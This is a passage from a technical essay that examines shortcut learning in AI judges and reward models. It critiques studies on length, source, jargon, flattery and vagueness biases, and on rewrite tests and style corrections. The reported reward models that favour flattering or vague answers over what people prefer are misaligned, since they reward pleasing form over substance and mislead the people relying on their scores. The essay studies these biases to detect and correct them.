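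| Arithmetic: answers are always between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 80.0 → 75.1 | 78.7 → 77.9 |

DPO's accuracy never falls by more than 2.5 points here, which makes it look the most robust, but it also trained less than SFT. DPO made one pass over the data, while SFT made three at nearly seven times the learning rate. A model that changes less during training also picks up less of a planted pattern, so the table can't show how much of DPO's apparent robustness comes from the method and how much from the lighter training.

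The date and word cues have almost no effect in any column, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it looks because these models write answers rather than judge pairs. An answer with a needless date can still be correct, while a judge that prefers the answer with a date will be wrong whenever the other one is better.

### Evidence from classifying single texts

The best-documented failures on new sources come from classifiers that label one text at a time, so they may not carry over to pairwise ranking. A classifier needs a cutoff between, say, "fake" and "real", and it can fail on a new source because all its scores rise together. That shift cancels in a pairwise comparison because it raises both texts' scores equally.

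*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular dataset of about 45,000 real and fake news articles. The real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only the subject field labelled every test article correctly. Under a random split, 19.4% of test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. Removing the subject field, the duplicates and the agency's name lowered the F1 score only from 0.994 to 0.981, and deleting the 1,000 most predictive words as well lowered it only to 0.926. The remaining cue was writing style, which dataset builders can't remove by filtering out individual words.

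Verma then trained on some subject categories and tested on others, comparing a linear model that uses word and phrase frequencies with DistilBERT, a small transformer. One of the measures, ROC-AUC, is pairwise because it is the chance that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one.

| | Average precision, random split | Average precision, new subjects | ROC-AUC, random split | ROC-AUC, new subjects |
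|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9995 | 0.9872 |
| DistilBERT | 1.0000 | 0.8711 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

The transformer was better on the random split but lost 2.5 times as much average precision on the new subjects (12.9 points against the linear model's 5.2). Verma concludes that it had fitted the style of the sources more closely. The transformer does seem to have lost more, since its average precision on the new subjects was below the linear model's in all five training runs. But the sizes of the losses need correcting, because Verma treats average precision as unaffected by the share of fake articles. It tends to drop when fake articles become rarer, and their share fell from 46% to 12%. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on that share, and by this measure the transformer lost 3.5 points and the linear model 1.2. Given a fake and a real article on the new subjects, both models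 would still have ranked them correctly more than 96% of the time.

They did so well partly because every real article on both sides of the split still came from Reuters, which left the main cue in place. Splitting by date exposed the shortcut even less. The linear model's average precision fell only to 0.9964, because house style hardly changed over the period.

The transformer's validation score was 0.9995 on articles from the training subjects, but its F1 score on new subjects was 0.26 at the default cutoff. A validation set used to choose between versions of a judge should therefore come from authors who appear in neither the training set nor the test set.

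Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, found a more severe failure with length. In one Urdu news dataset, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. A model fine-tuned on it had an F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles from the same dataset. On a second dataset, where both kinds average about 160 to 170 words, the model labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although half were real. The paper reports a macro F1 of 0.005 for this test, but labelling everything fake would score about 0.33, so the counts are safer to rely on. A model trained on the second dataset and tested on the first had an F1 of 0.771.

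Length is a plausible cause, but the evidence from Haroon's own check is less clear. Cutting every article in the first dataset to 50 words lowered F1 by only 0.007. The model could evidently do well with much less information about length, but the cap didn't remove all of it, since a 35-word article would still be shorter than a 117-word article cut to 50. Testing the capped model on the second dataset would have been more informative. A pairwise judge might also have kept its accuracy on the second dataset, because when both texts get similar bonuses for length, the bonuses cancel out.

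Both studies compare a few fixed datasets. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, varied the strength of the shortcut instead. Here style is the intended signal and content is the shortcut, the reverse of the usual worry about ranking benchmarks. Their classifier had to say which of two Bible translations a passage came from. At an overlap of 0, the two translations contributed entirely different passages, so the content alone gave the answer. At an overlap of 1, both contributed the same passages, and only the style differed. In general, the overlap is

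$$\alpha = 1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)},$$

where $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the style label and $I(C;S)$ is how much of it disappears once the passage is known.

| Overlap in training | Accuracy at the same overlap | Accuracy at full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier that scored best under its own training conditions scored worst once the shortcut was removed. Performance also improves gradually with overlap, which is encouraging for builders who can't fully balance their dataset. In a ranking benchmark, increasing overlap would mean raising the share of authors who have written both winning and losing texts.

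### A shortcut, or just a different task?

A fall in a judge's performance on new data may not show that it learned a shortcut, because the new texts may be harder and the new raters may value different things. Verma acknowledges a similar problem with a test on LIAR, a set of short political statements. The news classifiers' ROC-AUC was only 0.54 to 0.57, but the statements average 18 words and the training articles about 415, so the test changed the kind of text as well as the source.

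Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, avoid the problem by staying within one dataset, which keeps the task and the source of the labels the same. They choose training texts in which a cue such as sentiment correlates with the label differently than in the test set, and compare the result with training on an equally large random sample. On Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, changing the correlation with sentiment lowered one detector's accuracy from 89.7% to 31.0%. A harder task would push accuracy towards chance, so a score this far below 50% suggests that the detector relied on a cue that predicted the wrong label in the test set.

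However, the design is more convincing than any single figure from it, because the percentages are consistent with 26 and 9 correct answers out of only 29, and the effect varied a lot across the 16 datasets and four cues. Accuracy rose in seven of the 64 comparisons and didn't change in several others.

To test whether a judge of text pairs relies on source, a builder could set aside test pairs in which texts by source X beat texts by source Y. The builder could then train one judge on a random sample of the remaining pairs and another on the same number of pairs in which Y usually wins. If the second judge does much worse on the same test pairs, a change of task or raters can't explain the gap. The second judge's training set might contain more wrong labels, since those can collect in conflict pairs, but random errors alone would pull its accuracy towards 50%, not below it.

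With a truly new dataset, the builder needs other comparisons. In this invented example, the same language model is tested before and after fine-tuning:

| Judge | Old dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned on the old dataset | 80% | 63% |
| Fine-tuned on the new dataset | not tested | 78% |

The untuned model loses 6 points, which is a rough estimate of how much harder the new pairs are. The fine-tuned judge loses 17, so nearly all of its 12-point gain over the untuned model has disappeared. The last row shows that the new labels are predictable, so noise doesn't explain the loss. But the judge may have learned the original raters' standards, which is what fine-tuning is for, and the new raters may not share them. To check this, the builder can ask the original raters to label some of the new pairs. If the judge agrees with them no better than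 the untuned model does, a difference in the raters' taste can't explain the lost gain.

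## Rewriting the texts to see whether the judgment changes

Testing on new authors or a new dataset changes many things at once, including the subjects, the difficulty and sometimes the raters. A builder can change one thing at a time by rewriting the test texts. A judge of arguments should give a critique the same rating if only its style changes, but a different rating if only its argument changes.

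The Aunt Dahlia critiques show why a benchmark needs both kinds of edit. Critique 3, which rightly attacks the second premise, is about three times as long as Critique 1, which wrongly attacks the first. For a style edit, we could pad Critique 1 to the length of Critique 3 without adding a new point. For a content edit, we could keep most of Critique 3's wording but aim its objection at the first premise, so that it makes the same mistake as Critique 1.

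| Judge | Rating of Critique 1 after padding | Rating of Critique 3 after moving its objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the argument | Stays low | Falls |
| Counts words | Rises | Stays high |
| Reads the argument but adds a bonus for length | Rises | Falls |
| Gives every critique the same rating | Doesn't change | Doesn't change |

A judge has to evaluate the argument to pass both the style test and the content test. The style test alone would not catch a judge that rates every text the same, and a judge that simply favors longer texts would pass the content test.

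In a ranking benchmark, a style edit can expose a shortcut only if it changes the difference between the two texts. If a rewriter cuts every critique by a fifth, the longer one in each pair is still longer, so a judge that counts words will rank the rewrites as it ranked the originals. Padding only the weaker critique until it is the longer one is a harder test, because a judge that relies on length will then choose the wrong text.

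### Checking that a rewrite kept what it should

A language model told to change only the style of a text may also change its argument. This risk is especially high with weak critiques, because the model may fix a mistake or smooth over a muddled sentence that showed the author had misunderstood the point. If it does, the original rating no longer fits the rewritten text.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) told their rewriting model not to correct errors or change any numbers. For part of the study, they also chose a task whose answers a program can check. Each of the 400 prompts has a question and three formatting rules, such as a required number of paragraphs or a list of keywords, and simple string matching shows whether an answer follows the rules.

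A string check can't confirm that a rewrite preserves the argument, so people have to judge a sample. In LMCA, the original expert could rate some rewrites without knowing which critiques were rewritten. At 5 to 15 minutes for a short critique, 50 rewrites would take about 4 to 13 hours. She would also need to re-rate some unchanged critiques to show how much her ratings vary when the text stays the same.

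Rewriting can also change more than the feature under test. If a model makes a critique more formal, it will probably fix the typos too, and a judge's higher rating could be due to either change. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a method called RATE, which rewrites the text twice. The first rewrite adds the feature, and the second removes it again. The researchers then compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so most side effects of rewriting appear in both texts.

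Finally, the builder has to check that the edit removed the cue. If the aim is to hide whether a person or a machine wrote a critique, a source classifier retrained on the rewrites should do little better than guessing. Paraphrasing alone may not be enough. Sun and colleagues built a classifier that could tell five chatbots apart, and found that the differences persisted after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the answers.

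### A judge fine-tuned on LMCA

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used rewrites to test whether fine-tuning Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA teaches it to assess arguments. In the usual LMCA procedure, a model writes out its reasoning before rating a critique, and the final rating is the average of several runs. This takes a lot of compute, and training a model to do it is hard because the dataset has many ratings but few written explanations.

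The researchers instead asked for a single digit from 0 to 9 and read the model's probabilities for the next token. If $p_k$ is the probability of digit $k$, the rating is the average digit,

$$\hat r=\sum_{k=0}^{9}k\,p_k,$$

which they report on LMCA's scale from 0 to 1. The same critique always gets the same rating, because nothing is sampled.

In a small trial, Qwen ranked texts only slightly worse without reasoning. Its weighted ranking error, which counts each mistake in proportion to the gap between the human ratings, was 0.108 without reasoning and 0.100 with it. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.8, whose error was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.050 with it.

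For training, the researchers used a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the original model unchanged. The target was a bell curve over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating. With $\mu$ for that rating on the digit scale and $\sigma$ for the width of the curve, the target $t_k$ and the loss are

$$t_k\propto \exp\left(-\frac{(k-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \ell=-\sum_{k=0}^{9}t_k\log p_k .$$

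With an illustrative width of one digit and an expert rating of 5, the target puts 40% on 5, 24% each on 4 and 6, and about 5% each on 3 and 7. The loss is therefore smaller for a near miss than for a large one, which suits ratings that are uncertain. If the loss depended only on the average digit, the model could put half its probability on 0 and half on 9 for a middling critique.

Like the pairwise loss, this loss also falls if the judge merely learns that one kind of author tends to get lower ratings.

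After three epochs (passes through the training data), the fine-tuned judge had a lower error than untuned Qwen on the held-out critiques in all five splits. It closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both Claude models reasoned at length before rating. Most of the improvement came from weak critiques, which are mainly model-written. The researchers looked more closely at critiques in one test split that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

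| Author | Critiques | Mean rating, untuned | Rated 0.9 or higher, untuned | Rated 0.9 or higher, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The percentages correspond to about 17 model-written critiques and 4 human-written ones. A judge that had learned only to mark down model-written prose should still have overrated the 4 human-written critiques, but 4 critiques are too few to rely on.

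The fall to 0% could also come partly from a change in how the judge uses the scale. A judge that stopped rating any critique at 0.9 or higher, good or bad, would also produce 0%. This is plausible because the training targets spread probability over neighbouring digits, and after three epochs the ratings still fitted even the training data poorly. The share of strong critiques that the fine-tuned judge rates at 0.9 or higher would show how much the change of scale contributed. It can't explain everything, because a change of scale that kept the critiques in the same order would not have lowered the ranking error.

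### What the rewrites rule out

The researchers then tested the fine-tuned judge on rewritten critiques and on Mandarin translations. On the rewrites, it still did better than the untuned model. Results on the translations were mixed, and in two of the five splits it did worse than the untuned model.

They suspected they had stopped training too early, so they retrained on split 4 for twelve epochs. They set aside a quarter of the training positions for validation, which left 262 critiques for training instead of 343.

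| Judge | Weighted ranking error in English, split 4 | Weighted ranking error in Mandarin, split 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Qwen | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Fine-tuned for three epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| Fine-tuned for twelve epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

After three epochs, the improvement in Mandarin was 42% as large as the improvement in English. After twelve, it was 75% as large, and the judge did almost equally well in both languages. A judge that relied on English phrases or punctuation could not do this, so the result is good evidence against that kind of shortcut. But it comes from one split, and longer training may help less on the two splits where the Mandarin results were worse.

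The ordinary rewrites are weaker evidence than they seem. Rewriting barely changed the ratings, both before and after fine-tuning. One of the researchers' hypotheses is that untuned Qwen overrates machine prose because it sounds fluent or confident. If so, and if the rewrites had removed those qualities, its ratings of weak model-written critiques should have dropped. Either Qwen didn't depend on those qualities, or the rewrites left them in place.

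To check whether the rewrites removed the signs of origin, the researchers could fine-tune Qwen to predict only whether a person or a machine wrote each critique, then run it on the rewrites. If it still separated the two groups, the rewrites would be a poor test for a shortcut based on origin. The post also reports no check that the rewrites preserved the arguments.

Even a perfect paraphrase would leave several cues intact:

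| Cue | After paraphrase or translation | A test that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Particular phrases, spelling and punctuation | Mostly gone | The paraphrase itself |
| Which critique is longer | Usually the same | Pad the weaker critique, or match pairs on length |
| Number of objections | The same | Compare critiques with equally many objections |
| Order of the parts, such as a concession before the objection | Usually the same | Rearrange the critique |
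| Objections that language models typically raise | The same | Compare human critiques only with human ones |
| One author's favourite ideas and examples | The same | Same-author pairs, or held-out authors |

The researchers acknowledge that a judge could be using superficial cues that survive paraphrasing. They conclude that the results rule out explanations based purely on memorised wording, and the evidence supports this. In their summary, they also claim that spurious cues such as style can't be the only source of the improvement. That doesn't follow if "style" includes length, structure or the kind of argument a machine typically makes.

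### The checks that are still missing

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports no results for human-only pairs, same-author pairs, held-out authors or edits to the content, so it remains possible that much of the judge's improvement comes from recognising who or what wrote a critique.

The researchers could split LMCA's pairs by source, starting with the human-only pairs because they are the easiest, and compare the untuned and fine-tuned judges on each group. If fine-tuning helps only on mixed pairs, it has probably taught the judge to recognise whether a human or a model wrote a critique. If it also helps on model-only pairs, that explanation fails, because every critique in those pairs has the same kind of author. The estimates would be imprecise, because each group would contain only some of the 856 pairs in the first release.

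Even with human-only pairs, the judge could still favour one regular contributor over another. Same-author pairs would prevent this but are likely to be scarce, so holding out authors is more practical. For example, the researchers could remove every critique by their own team from the training set and check whether the judge still ranks the team's strong critiques correctly.

Editing the content of critiques would directly test whether the judge's ratings depend on the argument. An editor could introduce one fatal mistake into a strong critique while keeping its length about the same, as in the moved objection to Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. An editor could also repair the argument in a weak model-written critique while keeping its machine-like prose. The rating should then rise, but a judge that has mainly learned to reject machine-like prose would still rate the critique low.

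For each edit, an expert who doesn't know which version is the original only has to confirm which is better, so a full new set of ratings isn't needed. The judge's score is the share of edits on which its rating moves in the direction the expert confirmed. Outside researchers would first need access to the texts. According to Epoch AI, LMCA is not public, but researchers can request access from Redwood Research, which created it.

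### Edits that isolate one bias at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues varied five features common in language models' writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and made two versions of an answer to each question, meant to differ only in that feature. They tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three prompted models. Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

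The study measures skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with the added feature, and miscalibration, which is the share of pairs on which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Miscalibration averaged 39.4%.

Skew alone can overstate a bias when people share the models' preference. The models preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred them too, so reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs. Jargon and vagueness were more serious problems, because reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of those pairs.

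Miscalibration is less reliable as a measure when people have no clear preference. People chose the flattering answer only about half the time. If that is because most of them found the two versions equally good, the majority label is nearly random, and even a sensible judge would disagree with it on many pairs. It would help to know how often the same people give the same answer when asked twice.

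Some of the edits changed the content as well as the style. In the paper's example for length, the longer answer about exercise adds that people should jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day, which is new information that some readers might want. The vagueness edit deliberately removes specific claims, which counts here as a change in content, so a judge that prefers the vaguer answer has failed a content test.

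The researchers also looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. That is a weak cue for such a strong preference, so the models may have strengthened it during training, or they may have already preferred jargon because of earlier training. On the edited pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so the models tended to favour features that people slightly disliked.

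To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs along with some ordinary ones. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results varied a lot by feature:

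| Added feature | Change in miscalibration after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| List formatting | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

The researchers attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the reward models chose flattering answers less often than people did, and chose lists about as often as people did. Overcorrection is likely because the added feature always appears in the losing answer of each new pair, so a reward model can learn the opposite shortcut, "reject the answer with a list". Adding the feature to the preferred answer in some pairs, or to both answers, would make it a less reliable clue to the label.

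### Comparing two texts or scoring each alone

The format of the judgment can also affect how much style matters. Tripathi and colleagues compared two formats, picking between two answers shown together and scoring each answer separately from 1 to 7. They used four open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

In one experiment, judge models compared pairs of chatbot answers, either by choosing the better one or by scoring each separately. Another model then rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, and the judges evaluated the pair again. The rewrites reversed about 35% of the direct choices, but only 9% of the preferences implied by the separate scores. The rates were similar for all three styles.

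Some of the reversals may have been reasonable. The answers came from models as weak as LLaMA-13B, and a stronger model asked to make an answer sound expert could also make it clearer, even if told not to change the facts. Testing a neutral paraphrase of the losing answer would have shown how many choices change after any rewrite. Such improvements can't explain why the two formats differ so much, however, since both used the same rewritten answers.

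On the tasks with checkable formatting rules, the researchers compared answers that followed all the rules equally well. When judges scored each answer separately, the scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, as they should. Pairwise judges called a tie on only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. But a judge that gives every answer a 5 would also tie on every pair and never change its judgment, so a judge can resist style just by being insensitive to everything.

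The researchers therefore also ran a content test. They wrote answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting rules and compared them with an answer that followed them all. With no added style, both pairwise comparison and separate scoring usually identified the better answer. When the worse answer was also more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while accuracy with separate scores stayed about the same. A broken formatting rule is much easier to notice than a subtle flaw in an argument, though, so the advantage of separate scoring may be smaller on critiques than it was here.

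Style can still sway a judge that scores each text separately. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested also score each answer alone, yet they often preferred jargon and vagueness when people didn't. One possible reason is that reward models output decimal scores, so a small effect of style can decide a close pair. On a scale from 1 to 7, the same effect can disappear in a tie. The judge fine-tuned on LMCA also outputs a decimal and, unlike the four models in this experiment, has learned from labelled examples, so we can't infer from their 9% how it would respond.

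### Whether similar wording rules out a shortcut

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) report several checks for style shortcuts in a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can pick the answer that suits a particular user. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the user's requirements and one that deliberately avoids them. Ma and colleagues claim that the answers differ only in how well they meet those requirements, and that style doesn't reveal which is which.

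Their first piece of evidence is word overlap. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words two texts share. If the texts have $a$ and $b$ words and share $m$, its usual form is

$$\text{ROUGE-1}=\frac{2m}{a+b}.$$

The paired answers had an average overlap of 0.39 to 0.41, depending on the subject area. Ma and colleagues describe this as high and conclude that the answers are close in style, but they give no figure for comparison. Two answers to the same question share its topic words, and almost any two English texts share words like "the" and "of". A natural benchmark would be the overlap between two answers that both meet the user's requirements.

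A higher overlap wouldn't support the claim either. If every rejected answer copied its 100-word preferred answer exactly and added the same five-word closing line, the overlap would be 200/205, or 0.98. A judge could still get every pair right by looking for the closing line. A shortcut needs only one consistent difference, and average overlap gives almost no information about whether one exists.

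Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to separate preferred from rejected answers. One used only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, and the other used features such as length and punctuation. The classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time on held-out users. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so style carries some information about which answer is preferred, though Ma and colleagues take the result as evidence that style can't reliably identify it.

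Style is probably more informative in a direct comparison. If the classifiers label one answer at a time, as their description suggests, we can estimate their accuracy on pairs. We assume that their scores for the two kinds of answer follow normal curves of equal width, and that scores within a pair are independent. An accuracy of $A$ on single answers then becomes $\Phi\big(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$ on pairs, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 61% and 65%, this gives about 66% and 71%. All but one of the off-the-shelf reward models in the paper scored between 60% and 76% in each subject area. These models were never trained on the benchmark's labels, so they could not have learned its particular style cues, but a judge fine-tuned on pairs like these could reach a similar score from style alone.

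In the last check, Qwen2.5-32B paraphrased every answer, and the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points. As with LMCA, this is evidence against a dependence on exact wording, but the researchers don't report whether their style classifiers still worked on the paraphrases. The accuracies before paraphrasing also don't match the paper's main results. One of the Skywork reward models has an accuracy of 62.0% in this test but averages 68.5% in the main results, an unexplained difference about three times as large as the biggest change from paraphrasing.

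Human raters scored the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. For meeting the user's requirements, the preferred answers averaged at least 4.84 and the rejected ones at most 1.49, so the intended difference is large. But the rejected answers also scored lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Average helpfulness was 4.89 to 4.97 for preferred answers and 4.30 to 4.55 for rejected ones. A reward model could therefore do better than chance by picking the generally more helpful answer, without using any information about the user.

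### Biases that nobody thought to test

An edit can test only a property that someone has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over repeated rounds. The search found known biases and some new ones. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing.

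Few people would have thought to test for spacing, and checking the average length in words wouldn't detect it. A builder could run a similar search on a fine-tuned judge and then make edited pairs for each possible bias it finds. People should still compare those pairs, because the search can also find a feature that readers have good reason to prefer.

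## Correcting for style, and the risk of removing quality with it

Matching and rewriting both require new pairs or new texts, while a statistical correction can use the comparisons a builder already has. It estimates how much a difference in style shifts the outcome and subtracts that amount. The subtraction is easy to compute, but knowing whether it removed a bias or part of what made the texts good is much harder.

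### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

The best-known version comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a re-ranking of the chatbots on Chatbot Arena by the group that built the site. It gives each chatbot $m$ a Bradley-Terry strength $\beta_m$ and adds a term for each style feature $f$:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big),\qquad z_f=\text{norm}\left(\frac{f_A-f_B}{f_A+f_B}\right)$$

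LMSYS used four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each comparison, compute the difference in each feature relative to the total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Then rescale the differences so that the features are comparable.
2. Fit the strengths $\beta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together, by logistic regression on who won.
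3. Rank the chatbots by $\beta$ alone.

In an invented case with two authors, A and B, the only feature, $z$, is $+1$ if A's text is longer and $-1$ if B's is.

| | Comparisons | A wins | Log-odds that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's text is longer | 90 | 54 (60%) | $\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma=0.41$ |
| B's text is longer | 10 | 3 (30%) | $\beta_A-\beta_B-\gamma=-0.85$ |

Solving the two equations gives $\gamma=0.63$ and $\beta_A-\beta_B=-0.22$. A won 57 of the 100 comparisons, but the model predicts that A would win only about 44% at equal length, so B moves to the top of the ranking.

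The reversal depends on the ten comparisons in which B's text was longer. If A had won five of them instead of three, the corrected prediction would be 55% and A would stay ahead. If A's text had been longer every time, the data would determine only the sum $\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma$, and any split of it between author and length would fit equally well.

For the same reason, the method can rank authors or chatbots but not single texts. If every text has its own strength, a term for the raw difference in length is redundant, because each text's length is fixed and its strength can absorb the effect of length.

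On Chatbot Arena, length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. When it controlled for all four features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

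### One model in five styles

One way to test the correction is to apply it to texts that should score about the same. Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-70B to answer in different styles and had GPT-4-Turbo compare its answers with the reference model's. All five versions used the same model, so a perfect correction would give them about the same score, unless an instruction also changed the content.

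| Instruction to Llama-3.1-70B | Score | Score after style correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Correcting for style shrank the gap between the best and worst versions from 16 points to 7. It also removed the 9-point reward for extra detail, which supports Li and colleagues' claim that a model can't raise its corrected score just by writing more.

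The version with extra markdown is harder to interpret. Its uncorrected score was almost the same as the unmodified model's, so the judge didn't visibly reward the formatting, yet the correction lowered the score by 10 points. The regression estimates one coefficient for each feature across all models, so the correction may have been too large for this one. Alternatively, forcing headings into every answer may have made the content worse, while the judge's preference for formatting offset the loss. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the content of the answers.

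The same experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash was less successful. The gap between versions fell only from 18 points to 14, and the chatty and no-markdown versions stayed at least 13 points below the unmodified one. The no-markdown answers were a fifth shorter, so they may have contained less information.

### A reward model with separate heads

The regression corrects a ranking after the comparisons have been collected. *ODIN* (Lichang Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead builds the correction into the judge's training, for reward models that favour long answers. Its reward model separates content quality from length, and Chen and colleagues report a better trade-off between score and verbosity in models trained with it.

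Yang and colleagues adapted the method to EmoPrefer, the benchmark of paired emotion descriptions, and added a part for the source. A shared network reads a description $d$, and three linear outputs, called heads, each turn the result into a number. The reward is their sum:

$$r(d)=r_C(d)+r_L(d)+r_G(d)$$

The content head $r_C$ should measure quality, $r_L$ should absorb length, and $r_G$ should absorb the generator's record. The training loss has three parts:

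$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(d^+)-r(d^-)\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{dec}}+\lambda_o\,\mathcal L_{\text{orth}}$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dec}}=\big(|\rho(r_C,\ell)|-\rho(r_L,\ell)\big)+\big(|\rho(r_C,\pi)|-\rho(r_G,\pi)\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{orth}}=|w_C\cdot w_L|+|w_C\cdot w_G|$$

The first part is the usual pairwise loss, where $d^+$ is the preferred description and $d^-$ the other one. In the decorrelation part, $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch, $\ell$ is length and $\pi$ is the source prior. The loss rises if the content head correlates positively or negatively with length or the prior, and falls as the other two heads track them more closely. The last part pushes the content head's weights $w$ toward being perpendicular to the other heads' weights, so that the heads use different information from the shared network. Both $\lambda$ and $\lambda_o$ were 1.

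At test time, the researchers discard $r_L$ and $r_G$ and compare the descriptions by $r_C$ alone.

| Reward model | All pairs | Length-matched pairs | Conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, no decorrelation | 61.3 | 62.4 | 26.6 |
| Text only, content head | 50.5 | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| With video and sound, no decorrelation | 58.2 | 50.6 | 32.7 |
| With video and sound, content head | 46.2 | 45.8 | 58.4 |

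These are weighted F1 scores, and random guessing scores about 50.7 on all pairs. In the text model, the penalty worked as intended, reducing the content head's correlations with length and with the prior to below 0.1. But the resulting head could not predict the annotators' choices.

### What a content head at chance can mean

Yang and colleagues conclude that almost no signal remains once style is removed. But the text-only model would find almost no signal in a sound benchmark either, because it was not given the video. It might detect a vague or self-contradictory description, but it could not check one against the person's face or voice. Its score of 50.5 is therefore weak evidence that the labels lack content.

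The version with video and sound is more informative, and it did no better. Its head leans slightly against the prior whatever the label is, as Yang and colleagues also observe, so its 58.4 on conflict pairs is not evidence that it found real content. If we treat weighted F1 as accuracy, the head picked the prior's favourite on about 40% of the pairs where the label agrees with the prior and 42% of the conflict pairs. A head that had found real content would pick the favourite more often when the label agrees.

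Yang and colleagues acknowledge that decorrelation might remove real quality that varies with style. The penalty on $\pi$ almost certainly does this if some generators are more accurate than others. The source prior is each generator's average result, so a judge that predicted every label correctly would correlate with it. The penalty therefore rules out such a judge, even on a flawless benchmark.

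We can estimate how far this alone would lower the score. Suppose the gap in quality between two descriptions is the sum of a part due to their generators and an individual part, both normally distributed and independent, with the individual part making up a share $s$ of the variance. A content head that measured the individual part perfectly, and nothing else, would identify the better description with probability

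$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

Here $\pi$ is the number 3.14, and the formula gives 75% for $s=0.5$ and 60% for $s=0.1$. If 19% of the labels are wrong, as the first version of EmoPrefer estimates, the head would still match about 65% and 56% of them. So removing the quality differences between generators can explain a fall to chance on its own only if descriptions by the same generator hardly differ in quality. Otherwise, the head failed to detect the quality differences that remained.

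The reward model had only 7 billion parameters, saw only 12 frames of each video and scored each description without seeing the other. Even before decorrelation, it did worse than the fine-tuned judges that read both descriptions (58.2 against 66.8 for the versions with video and sound). It scored 50.6 on length-matched pairs, which suggests that it had learned little about the descriptions beyond their length and source, so there was little else for decorrelation to preserve.

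Of the three explanations, a weak model seems to me the hardest to dismiss. The researchers could test it with a positive control, changing the emotion in accurate descriptions to contradict the video while keeping the wording and length otherwise the same. Both versions would then have the same style and source. If the content head can't pick the accurate version, its failure on the original pairs is weak evidence about the labels. If it can, the case that the original labels contain little usable content becomes much stronger. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the data and judges they tested.

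### Why votes alone can't separate bias from quality

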